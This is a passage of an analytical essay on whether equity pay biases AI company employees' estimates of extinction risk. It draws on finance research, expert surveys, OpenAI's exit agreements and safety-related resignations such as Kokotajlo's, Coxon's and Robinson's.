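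### The money that executives had already taken out

In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) reject the common story that the leaders of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers lost their fortunes along with their firms. They argue that measuring losses from the peak share price leaves out everything the executives had collected while prices were rising. They added up, in 2009 dollars, what the top five people at each bank received from 2000 to 2008, excluding salaries.

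| Top five executives together | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Share sales, after the cost of buying shares | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value left after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Total received | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of holdings at the start of the period | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

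Ordinary investors who held the shares throughout lost most of their money. The executives kept every bonus from the good years, including 2006, when both banks reported record profits. Lehman's five executives sold about 23.5 million shares from 2000 to 2007, not counting one who left early, and still held about 18.8 million at the start of the bank's last year.

An executive who sells shares regularly can gain from a strategy that harms the bank, even if she can't predict when it will fail. Suppose a strategy raises the share price by 10% now but has a 20% chance of bankrupting the bank later, and investors don't notice the danger. An owner who keeps $100 million in shares ends up with $88 million on average, so he should oppose the strategy. An executive who sells 60% of the same holding at the higher price collects $66 million and keeps shares worth $35.2 million on average. Her total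 is $101.2 million, so she should support it.

Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the executives didn't foresee the collapse, since executives who did would have sold everything they could. They also say their figures don't establish that pay influenced any decision. An executive who saw no danger would have acted the same way under any pay scheme. They conclude only that the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) group this view under the name "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis" and contrast it with Fahlenbrach and Stulz's.

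Both sides therefore agree that the executives didn't expect their banks to fail. They disagree about whether the executives' pay gave them a reason to take too much risk, and neither side observed what the executives would have done under different pay.

The net gains in the table are also weaker evidence of a bad incentive than they appear. An executive's incentive depends on how her next decision will change her wealth, and money she banked in 2003 is safe whatever she decides in 2007. Cayne held shares worth over $1 billion at the end of 2006, so he had strong reasons to want Bear Stearns to survive. He came out only about $28 million ahead over the period. Fuld came out about $222 million ahead, but he too would have been far richer if Lehman had survived.

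Keeping shares is also a less reliable sign of confidence than buying a house. Cheng and colleagues preferred to study homes partly because loyalty can affect whether people hold their employer's shares. A chief executive who sells heavily may also frighten investors and lower the price of his remaining shares.

### What a housing crash leaves behind

People survive a housing crash and can study it afterward. In 2011 researchers could look up who had bought which house in 2005, and lawyers could obtain emails that the senders had expected to stay private. After human extinction, nobody could find out whether an AI company's staff had been sincere, so any study of their beliefs has to happen beforehand, while it is still unclear whether they are mistaken.

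The methods also work less well for extinction. Someone who expects house prices to fall can sell her home and rent, but selling shares offers no protection against extinction. A founder who keeps $20 billion in shares probably doesn't expect his company to go bankrupt, but his decision reveals almost nothing about how likely he thinks extinction is.

For the same reason, the argument about cashing out is weaker when the risk is extinction. Suppose the 20% risk in the earlier example is of extinction instead of bankruptcy. The executive who sold 60% of her shares would also lose her $66 million in cash, unless she had already spent it. Her average falls to $88 million, the same as for the owner who kept everything, so she should oppose the strategy. Regular share sales are more likely to encourage risks of smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that ruins the company but leaves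 its former shareholders rich.

Some differences between AI staff and bankers suggest that AI staff would be more careful, and others suggest they would be less careful. The prospect of death gives AI staff a stronger reason to find out the truth than the prospect of losing a holiday home gave bankers. But bankers misjudged the housing market even with decades of house prices to learn from, and AI staff have no past extinctions to study. The experiments on wishful thinking generally found a larger bias when the evidence was less clear.

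Bankers also knew that a crash could bring lawsuits and ruin their careers. If those threats weren't enough to make them see the danger, AI companies shouldn't rely on similar ones to keep their staff realistic about risk.

### Forecasts that led to better jobs

Stock analysts predict companies' profits for a living, and they can benefit from optimism without owning any shares. A brokerage earns commissions when investors trade, and its investment bank earns fees from the companies its analysts write about. Both businesses do better when the analysts are optimistic.

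In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) tested whether this enthusiasm helps analysts' careers. They followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 US brokerages between 1983 and 2000, and classed about ten brokerages each year as prestigious. They measured how often each analyst's forecasts were higher than the average of other analysts' forecasts for the same company, and compared analysts who were similar in accuracy, experience and the number of companies they covered.

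In a typical year, 2.7% of experienced analysts at ordinary brokerages moved to a prestigious one, compared with a little over 5% of the most optimistic tenth. Among analysts at prestigious brokerages, about 7.8% moved to a less prestigious one in a typical year, compared with less than 5% of the most optimistic. The most pessimistic tenth did slightly worse than average, but the difference could be due to chance.

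Accuracy also affected analysts' careers. The least accurate tenth of analysts were about 62% more likely than others to move down and about half as likely to move up. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, when an analyst's brokerage had recently taken more of the companies she covered public. Accuracy also mattered less during the technology boom of the late 1990s. Being in the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's chance of moving down by about 8 percentage points before 1996, but by less than 5 from 1996 to 2000. Optimism seemed to matter more in those years, but that change was less certain.

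These results cover what analysts published and don't show whether the analysts believed their optimistic forecasts. Some may have raised their numbers to please their employers. Others may already have been optimists when the prestigious firms hired them. Hong and Kubik recount press reports that Jonathan Cohen, who wouldn't go along with technology companies' own projections, left the brokerage Merrill Lynch, and that Henry Blodget, who was happy to use them, replaced him.

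Promotion can change the views at the top of a profession even if no individual changes their mind. Suppose a tenth of analysts at ordinary brokerages are strong optimists. At the rates Hong and Kubik found, these optimists would make up almost a fifth of those who move up each year. If AI companies promote safety researchers who find reasons to release models, senior safety staff could become steadily more relaxed about risk in the same way, without money influencing any individual's opinion.

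The danger may be greater in AI safety because the reward for accuracy is weaker. Companies report profits every few months, so investors soon learn which analysts were right, but there is no similar test of a safety researcher's estimate of extinction risk.

Prospective employers can influence forecasts as well. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, by Horton, Serafeim and Wu, studied analysts who forecast the profits of banks, some of which might later hire them. An analyst's first forecast of the year for a possible future employer tended to be relatively optimistic, and her last relatively pessimistic. The same analysts didn't do this for banks that were unlikely to hire them.

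This pattern seems to reflect what analysts said more than what they believed. A low forecast just before the results come out helps a bank's managers by letting them announce that it beat expectations. An analyst who wants a job at the bank therefore has a reason to switch from high forecasts to low ones, whatever she privately thinks. Wishful thinking, by contrast, should make her hopeful all year.

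The pattern became stronger after the Global Settlement, a 2003 agreement in which US regulators made large banks separate their stock research from their deal-making. Horton and colleagues treat the settlement as a sudden change in analysts' career concerns. If it reduced what analysts could earn in their current jobs, working for one of the banks they covered may have become more attractive. Similarly, if an AI company stopped giving shares to its safety staff, concern for their career capital might still bias their judgments.

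Credit-rating analysts, who grade how likely companies are to repay their debts, too sometimes go to work for the companies they grade. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts had rated their future employers too generously, but not the other companies they covered, so general optimism can't explain the difference. Some may have inflated their ratings to help them get a job. Others may have sincerely admired a company and gone to work there for that reason.

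Outside testers who check AI models for dangerous abilities are in a similar position if they hope to work for the developer one day. Even without shares in the company, they have a reason not to annoy it.

### Optimism and the share price at Google

Technology workers' forecasts have also moved with their employer's share price. In the 2000s Google ran internal prediction markets, where staff bet play money on questions such as whether a project would finish on time, and could win small prizes. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2009) found that outcomes that were good for Google happened less often than the market prices implied. This optimism was greater on days when Google's shares were rising.

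Many of these employees owned shares or options, so a rising price made them richer and may have made them more hopeful about the company. But a rising price can also put people who own no shares in a good mood. Good news about Google could also have raised both the share price and employees' honest estimates, although news that justified higher estimates shouldn't have made the estimates less accurate.

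The same researchers found that newly hired employees tended to bet optimistically. If optimism depended only on the size of a person's stake, early employees should have been the most optimistic, since they usually own the most. New staff may have seen few projects run late, or they may have joined because they were enthusiastic about the company.

Experience seems to have reduced the optimism in Google's prediction markets. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) found that these markets became less biased over time, and that experienced and successful traders tended to bet against the optimism. These traders could learn from their mistakes because they lived to see the answer to every question.

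An AI company could set up a similar market on whether the next round of safety tests will find a serious problem. If its staff became more confident that the tests would find nothing serious on days when the company's shares rose for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a cut in interest rates, new information about the model couldn't explain the change. To separate the effect of wealth from that of a good mood, the company could compare employees who still hold their shares with those who have sold them, although the two groups might differ in other ways.

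## What surveys show about insiders' risk estimates

Several surveys have asked AI experts how likely a catastrophe is. If owning shares biases beliefs, people who work for AI companies should give lower estimates than outsiders who started with similar views. Most of the surveys can't be used to test this because they don't publish results by employer, and none reports what respondents owned.

### Industry and academic researchers

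The best comparison of industry and academic researchers comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and asked many of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% both in industry and in academia.

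The survey also asked people to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task. Respondents in industry gave a median probability of 12.75% to an extremely good outcome and 30% to a fairly good one, compared with 10% and 25% in academia. The two groups had the same medians for the neutral and bad outcomes. People in industry may be slightly more optimistic, but Grace and colleagues found that most background characteristics had no statistically significant link to these answers, and they don't list employment among the exceptions.

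The matching 5% medians are weaker evidence than they seem. "Industry" could include a researcher at a bank or a car maker, whose pay hardly depends on whether advanced AI succeeds. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in one group's estimates can leave its median at 5%. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among people who answered the survey as among those who ignored it. If those who ignored it were less worried than those who answered, the results overstate industry researchers' worry.

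*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a smaller survey and reports safety researchers' answers separately. The 111 respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. The statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated received an average rating of 3.57 from respondents in industry, 3.27 from academics and 1.57 from safety researchers.

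The gap between industry and academia is in the direction you would expect if pay biased beliefs. But only 18 respondents were from industry, and judging by how widely the answers varied, chance would produce a gap that large at least a third of the time. On some other statements, industry respondents looked slightly more worried than academics. For example, they were less inclined to agree that safety work wastes time, or that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

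Field also asked how soon people wanted AI that is better at research than the best human scientists. In industry, 36% wanted it as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. This question is more about what people would choose than what they believe, but the industry group was so small that 36% is only about five or six people.

### Panels from 2026

More recent surveys have produced higher estimates, though they asked about different events.

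In February 2026, before a private summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields, 59 attendees agreed to share their estimates publicly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), published later that year, reports a study of 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and charities. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of experts who were surveyed in May and June.

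| Survey | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34.1%, range 5–95% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | AI with dangerous capabilities causes, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
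| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 10% if AI progress is rapid, 2% if it is slow |

The safety leaders' question didn't require AI to be the cause. It also combined extinction with disempowerment, which might leave people alive and their property worth something. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely. The published results don't show how many of the 59 worked for AI companies, or whether those people gave different answers.

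Saeri and colleagues asked experts about smaller disasters, most of which AI shareholders would survive. They don't compare answers from industry and academia. They acknowledge that some experts may work for organisations with a commercial interest in AI, but argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them in aggregate limits the influence of those interests. Anonymity makes it easier for an employee to say what she thinks, but if her shares have already changed what she thinks, averaging her answer with other experts' answers only makes the bias harder to see.

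Someone could reanalyse the study's public data by employer if the files record each expert's employer. The first-round answers would suit this best, because experts who see each other's reasoning may give more similar answers in later rounds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would suit the comparison best. The panel began with 76 industry respondents, 20 of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's description of the panel. When the institute compared its expert groups on how fast they expected AI to advance, only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. So people in industry don't seem to expect much faster progress than economists or policy experts do. But the institute's post on catastrophe doesn't give separate results for industry.

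If it did, separate answers for rapid and slow progress would be more useful than a single overall estimate. For example, an insider might think rapid progress is 80% likely and would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, while an outsider thinks it is 25% likely and would carry a 10% risk. If both put the risk from slow progress at 2%, their overall estimates are almost the same, at 4.4% and 4%, even though the insider's estimate of the risk from rapid progress is half the outsider's. Shareholders might well overestimate the chance of rapid progress and underestimate its danger, because they gain if AI advances quickly and turns out to be safe.

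### What company leaders and their staff say

People in the field call their estimate of the chance of catastrophe their "p(doom)". Some mean human extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, so two people who give the same number may disagree about how likely extinction is.

Several leaders at AI companies consider the risk high. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 10–30% as the estimate of Elon Musk, who founded xAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads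 a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

These numbers are close to those of two famous scientists on the same list who don't run AI companies, Yoshua Bengio (20%) and Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%). But the list also includes Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, at below 0.01%, and the academic Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. People get onto lists like this because their views are newsworthy, so we can learn little about insiders or outsiders in general by comparing the ones listed. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a similar collection, marks which estimates come from people who build or fund AI systems and warns against comparing the numbers directly.

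Ordinary staff may be much less worried than their leaders. In an online discussion, an OpenAI employee guessed at colleagues' views, and other people took this to mean that most staff at AI companies don't take extinction seriously. The employee thought this was normal, since most people at Amazon presumably don't have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones either. This is one person's impression, and no survey has tested it.

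If the impression is right, it fits Brunnermeier and Parker's model of wishful thinking better than Mayraz's. Junior staff are more biased than their leaders in the first model and less biased in the second. But hiring could also explain the difference. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they owned any of the company, whereas someone hired to work on billing software at a company of several thousand people may never have thought about extinction.

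Company leaders may also have reasons to sound alarmed. Warning that their product could end the world implies that the product is extremely powerful, which may attract investors. Such warnings may also help recruit researchers who care about safety. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that when Hubinger gave his estimate a few weeks before Anthropic's listing, many people dismissed it as either a blunder or "fear marketing".

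Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That was a year or more before the shares went on sale, so his estimates are hard to explain as a tactic for the listing alone, but Anthropic was already raising money from private investors. Even if he is sincere, a high estimate doesn't show that his shares have had no effect on it, since he might have said 50% without them.

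### Why a gap between insiders and outsiders proves little

Who takes part in a survey can affect the average estimate far more than pay is likely to. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, which used a version of Grace and colleagues' extinction question. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

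People also select themselves into jobs. Those who worry about AI apply to safety teams, while those who don't are more likely to apply to product teams. In Field's survey, the gap between safety researchers and industry was almost seven times the gap between industry and academia. If just three of the 18 industry respondents had been safety researchers with typical views for that group, the industry average would have fallen from 3.57 to about 3.24, slightly below the academics' average. Someone on a company's safety team could reasonably have chosen either the safety or the industry category, so the result depends partly on how a few people classified themselves.

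Departures also change the average risk estimate. The OpenAI employee reported that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who care a lot often become stressed and leave. Suppose a company has 20 worried employees who put the risk at 30% and 80 who put it at 5%, for an average of 10%. If half of the worried employees leave, the average falls to 7.8%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

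Hiring can hide a real effect of pay. If nobody leaves and the company recruits ten more safety researchers who put the risk at 30%, the average rises to 11.8%. If owning shares then lowers everyone's estimate by a tenth of its value, the average falls to 10.6%, which is still higher than before the hiring. A reporter comparing the two staff surveys would conclude that people at the company had become more worried, even though each person's estimate had fallen.

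These changes can happen fast. The same employee said that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year. At that rate, at least half of the people in any annual staff survey would have joined since the previous one.

People who have thought more about AI risk tend to be more worried, which is also hard to interpret. In Grace and colleagues' survey, their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Another table shows a much wider gap on the question about long-run effects, with 71% of the first group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That conflicts with the median of 5% that the paper reports for the same group on the same question, so the smaller gap is safer to rely on. Thinking about the danger may make people more worried, but worried people also have more reason to think about it, as Grace and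 colleagues note.

### Asking the same people before and after

A better study would follow individuals. Researchers would question people who had received a job offer from an AI company before they decided whether to accept it, and then question them again every year, including those who turned the job down and those who later quit. The effect of joining would be

(change among those who joined) − (change among those who declined)

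Suppose the joiners start with a risk estimate of 12% and the decliners with 20%, and two years later the estimates are 9% and 21%. The gap has grown from 8 points to 12. The initial 8 points come from selection, and the other 4 appeared afterwards. Subtracting the decliners' change from the joiners' change removes the effect of public news about AI, which both groups have seen.

Repeated surveys like this are practical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's likely impact on society twice, nine months apart, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer on a ten-level scale. Asking the same panel repeatedly may also help separate real changes of mind from random variation, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out.

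Pay still wouldn't explain all 4 points in the example. New employees also gain colleagues, loyalties and access to test results that outsiders haven't seen. To isolate pay, the researchers would have to record how much equity each person owns and compare similar people who own different amounts. For example, two engineers might join the same team a month apart, one just before a funding round and one just after. If the first can buy shares at $20 and the second at $60, then at a market price of $83 the first gains $63 a share and the second $23. They have the same job and see the same test results, so if the first became less worried than the second, the shares would be a likely reason.

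Researchers could also test whether employees' beliefs change when their shares vest or when they sell them, but each test has a weakness. The company sets vesting dates years in advance, so news about AI can't affect them. But an employee may start to think of the shares as hers on the day she receives the offer, and her beliefs could then shift long before the shares vest. Employees choose when to sell, so those who sell early may already be more worried. If more people wanted to sell in a tender offer than the company could allow, it could solve this problem by choosing the sellers by lottery. Researchers could then compare the winners with the losers.

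The survey should ask both about extinction and about whether the next model needs more testing, because owning shares is more likely to distort beliefs about a delay than beliefs about extinction. If it also asked for predictions about the next year, researchers could check who was right.

An outside body would have to hold the answers in confidence, because an exact shareholding could identify an early employee. Researchers would also have to work hard to keep people in the study. Only 87 of 111 people reached the final third of Field's survey, even though it took one sitting. In a study lasting several years, people who leave the company are the most likely to drop out, and their views may have changed most.

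The number of people the study would need depends on the size of the effect. Suppose individual estimates typically drift by about 10 percentage points between surveys for reasons unrelated to pay. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in estimates from 5% to 1%, researchers would need about 100 people in each of two groups. To detect a fall from 5% to 4.3%, the small effect calculated earlier from Mayraz's model, they would need about 3,200 in each group. That is about 6,400 people in total, more than Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. With the 20 people from leading AI companies on the Forecasting Research Institute's original panel, they could reliably detect only a shift of 6 points or more.

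So far, the closest thing to a before-and-after record is the public statements of a few well-known people. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined the company's board in September 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his earlier estimate as 46%. Axios reported that, as he joined, he wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it without better safety methods. That records his view at the start. To see whether it changes, someone would have to ask him for the same estimate again after a few years on the board.

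## Resignations, exit agreements and whistleblowers

People who leave an AI company know what its staff say in private, and they no longer have to please a manager. Their public statements would be a good guide to insiders' views if they could speak freely. But until May 2024, former OpenAI employees who criticised the company risked losing their vested equity.

### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitled holders to a share of the company's future profits. The units vested over time, and staff could sell them only in tender offers that OpenAI arranged.

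On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI asked these employees to sign a release giving up legal claims against the company when they left. The release included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred anyone who signed from criticising OpenAI or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised OpenAI, could lose all their vested units.

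Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team since 2022, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which put his OpenAI equity at risk. *The New York Times* valued the equity at about $1.7 million, and he wrote on the forum LessWrong that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Losing it would have left the family with $300,000 or less.

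In the long run he might have lost much more. Investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion in early 2024 and $852 billion in August 2026. Part of that increase came from selling new shares, so his units can't have risen tenfold, but they are probably worth several times what they were when he left.

The day after Piper's report, Sam Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they signed. He admitted that the exit papers had included a provision for cancelling it, said he hadn't known about the provision, and called it one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed while running the company.

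On 22 May Piper published leaked documents that made this harder to believe. The company's termination letters gave departing employees 60 days to sign the release or lose their vested units. In two cases the release expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. The documents that set up the company holding the staff's equity also gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel a former employee's units. Altman signed those documents in April 2023. He may not have read them closely, but departing employees had to base their decisions on the letters they received.

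The same documents let OpenAI exclude former employees from tender offers. Staff couldn't sell their units anywhere else, so someone with $1 million in units might never have been able to turn any of them into cash. The threat of exclusion could put pressure even on people who trusted OpenAI not to cancel their units.

The next day OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo kept his equity. It also released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, except where it had made the same promise in return.

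Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity, but the threat to do so could still have done harm. If every departing employee had signed and stayed quiet because of the threat, OpenAI would never have needed to carry it out.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left OpenAI about a year earlier, wrote after the company released him from his exit agreement that he had signed it only to avoid losing his vested equity. This is unusually clear evidence that pay affected what someone said, because Hilton described his own motive and spoke up once his equity was no longer at risk, although the publicity probably made that easier too.

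In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that his company had also included these agreements in some severance deals. He said it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Someone who turns down severance gives up an extra payment, whereas people leaving OpenAI stood to lose pay they had already earned.

### What the equity is worth to a pessimist

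Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. If he meant extinction, and expected it before he could sell his units, they would have a 30% chance of being any use to him, so $1.7 million in units would be worth $510,000 to him on average. A colleague with the same units who put the risk at 5% would value them at $1,615,000.

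Pay that depends on survival gives the most pessimistic people the weakest reason to keep quiet, because they expect it to be worth the least. An employee who thinks extinction is unlikely, but has seen her team rush an important test, stands to lose almost the full value of her equity by speaking out. The people who resign publicly are therefore probably more pessimistic than the average worried employee.

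This difference shrinks when staff can sell their shares soon. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2030 can still spend the money from a tender offer next month, so she has a good reason to stay silent until the sale.

### The right to warn and the securities complaint

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing former staff from non-disparagement agreements, 13 people published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven had left OpenAI, four still worked there, one worked at Google DeepMind, and one had left Google DeepMind.

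They asked AI companies for four commitments. The companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop threatening people's vested pay to enforce them. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let staff discuss risks publicly as long as staff protected trade secrets. Finally, they would not punish anyone who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

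All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two of the former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to give his name. OpenAI's promise about vested units had removed one reason for silence, but people who still worked there had unvested units, salaries and future references to think about.

The signers also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared came from acts that were not yet illegal.

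Some of OpenAI's agreements may have been illegal. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids companies from hindering reports of possible securities law violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

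The rule covers private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made people give up whistleblower rewards. The fine was less than a seventh of what Kokotajlo stood to lose, so a similar one would hardly have deterred a company of OpenAI's size.

### Leaving with and without the shares

Most people who resigned over safety didn't give up equity on this scale, and some moved to a rival. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under control, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He then joined Anthropic, which also pays its staff in equity. He may have lost little by criticising OpenAI, and the criticism could even have helped his new employer.

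That August, Kokotajlo said that resignations had cut the number of OpenAI researchers working on the safety of future human-level AI from about 30 to about 16. Fortune (2024) later reported that those who had left included John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Schulman also went to Anthropic.

People also resign publicly for reasons other than fear of extinction. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who publicly resigned from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote about several connected crises in the world and constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Counting resignations therefore overstates how many people left because they feared a catastrophe.

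Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, aged 27. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was leaving the industry altogether. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

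Coxon left Anthropic with no equity, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He had worked there for four months, and staff must stay for six before any equity vests. He would have reached six months in about November, when Anthropic listed on the stock market.

The size of his grant isn't public, but suppose his offer had included $8 million in stock units that vested evenly over four years. An eighth of them, worth $1 million, would have vested after six months. He would have forfeited the other $7 million whether he left in November or two months earlier, so leaving earlier would have cost him $1 million plus two months' salary.

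A statement against interest is a claim that loses the speaker money or standing. Coxon's resignation was one. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still owned equity in OpenAI. If he had criticised only Anthropic, he might have profited from damaging OpenAI's rival. But he criticised both companies, and he wants governments to slow the whole industry, which would probably make his OpenAI equity less valuable.

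Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but it isn't evidence that he was right. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Outsiders can judge that argument without knowing what he gave up.

On 9 November Coxon spoke with the political scientist Rob Reich in front of about 200 people at Stanford University. According to Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, Coxon said that the leading AI companies want to go as fast as possible and talk about slowing down only to prevent a "mass exodus" of their staff.

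If Coxon is right about the companies' motives, their employees have considerable power as a group. Unvested equity weakens that power, because everyone who joins a mass resignation forfeits their own. But his claim is hard to check, because a chief executive who sincerely wanted to slow down but thought that rivals would carry on regardless might make the same speeches and decisions.

Coxon also accused Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, of saying only things that benefit their stock price. If so, pay affects what they say, though they might sincerely believe it.

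Coxon didn't think his own sacrifice had achieved much, and said he was "still shouting into the wind". He thinks political pressure on governments is more effective than protests inside companies. He wants an international body to monitor AI chips and limit the training of new models to 5% of their computing power. When Reich asked what careers students should choose, Coxon said that people with technical skills had about a year left to contribute at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

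### Speaking out without resigning

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, which drew accusations of "fear marketing". Stanciuc reported that he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". Alignment here means making such a system reliably pursue the goals people intend.

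The second remark is harder to dismiss as marketing, because admitting that the company has no plan to control its product does not help sell shares. Hubinger wrote it about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing. If the remark lowered the share price at all, the effect was too small to stop the company from raising a record amount.

Junior employees may not be able to infer much about their own freedom to speak from Hubinger's example. A company would be embarrassed to dismiss the leader of its alignment research for discussing the risks of AI, but few people would notice if it passed over a new engineer for promotion.

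Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Both their jobs and what they owned could help explain this. Coxon had no vested Anthropic equity and helped to make models more capable, while Hubinger works on making them safer. A person who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could reasonably leave the first job and keep the second, even with no shares at stake.

David Robinson also worked in safety, but he left OpenAI after three and a half years in which he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities in new models. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He blamed OpenAI's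 culture more than any missing rule, saying that its rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. A week later, he repeated that the "culture is broken" in an interview for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

If Robinson is right, paying people differently might not fix the problem. A team that has two weeks to test a model will miss things even if nobody on it owns shares. But the chance to make money from an early launch may be one reason the team has only two weeks.

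Some readers were more interested in Robinson's finances than in his argument. One suggested that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and have sold, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Another joked that Robinson had made enough money from AI to say whatever he liked about it.

Disclosing shareholdings would help, but owning shares doesn't make criticism less believable. If Robinson still has OpenAI equity, his essay could have reduced its value, which would mean he wrote it against his own financial interest. If he has sold everything, the essay cost him less, but he also has no financial reason to hide his views. Owning shares in a rival would be a better reason for suspicion.

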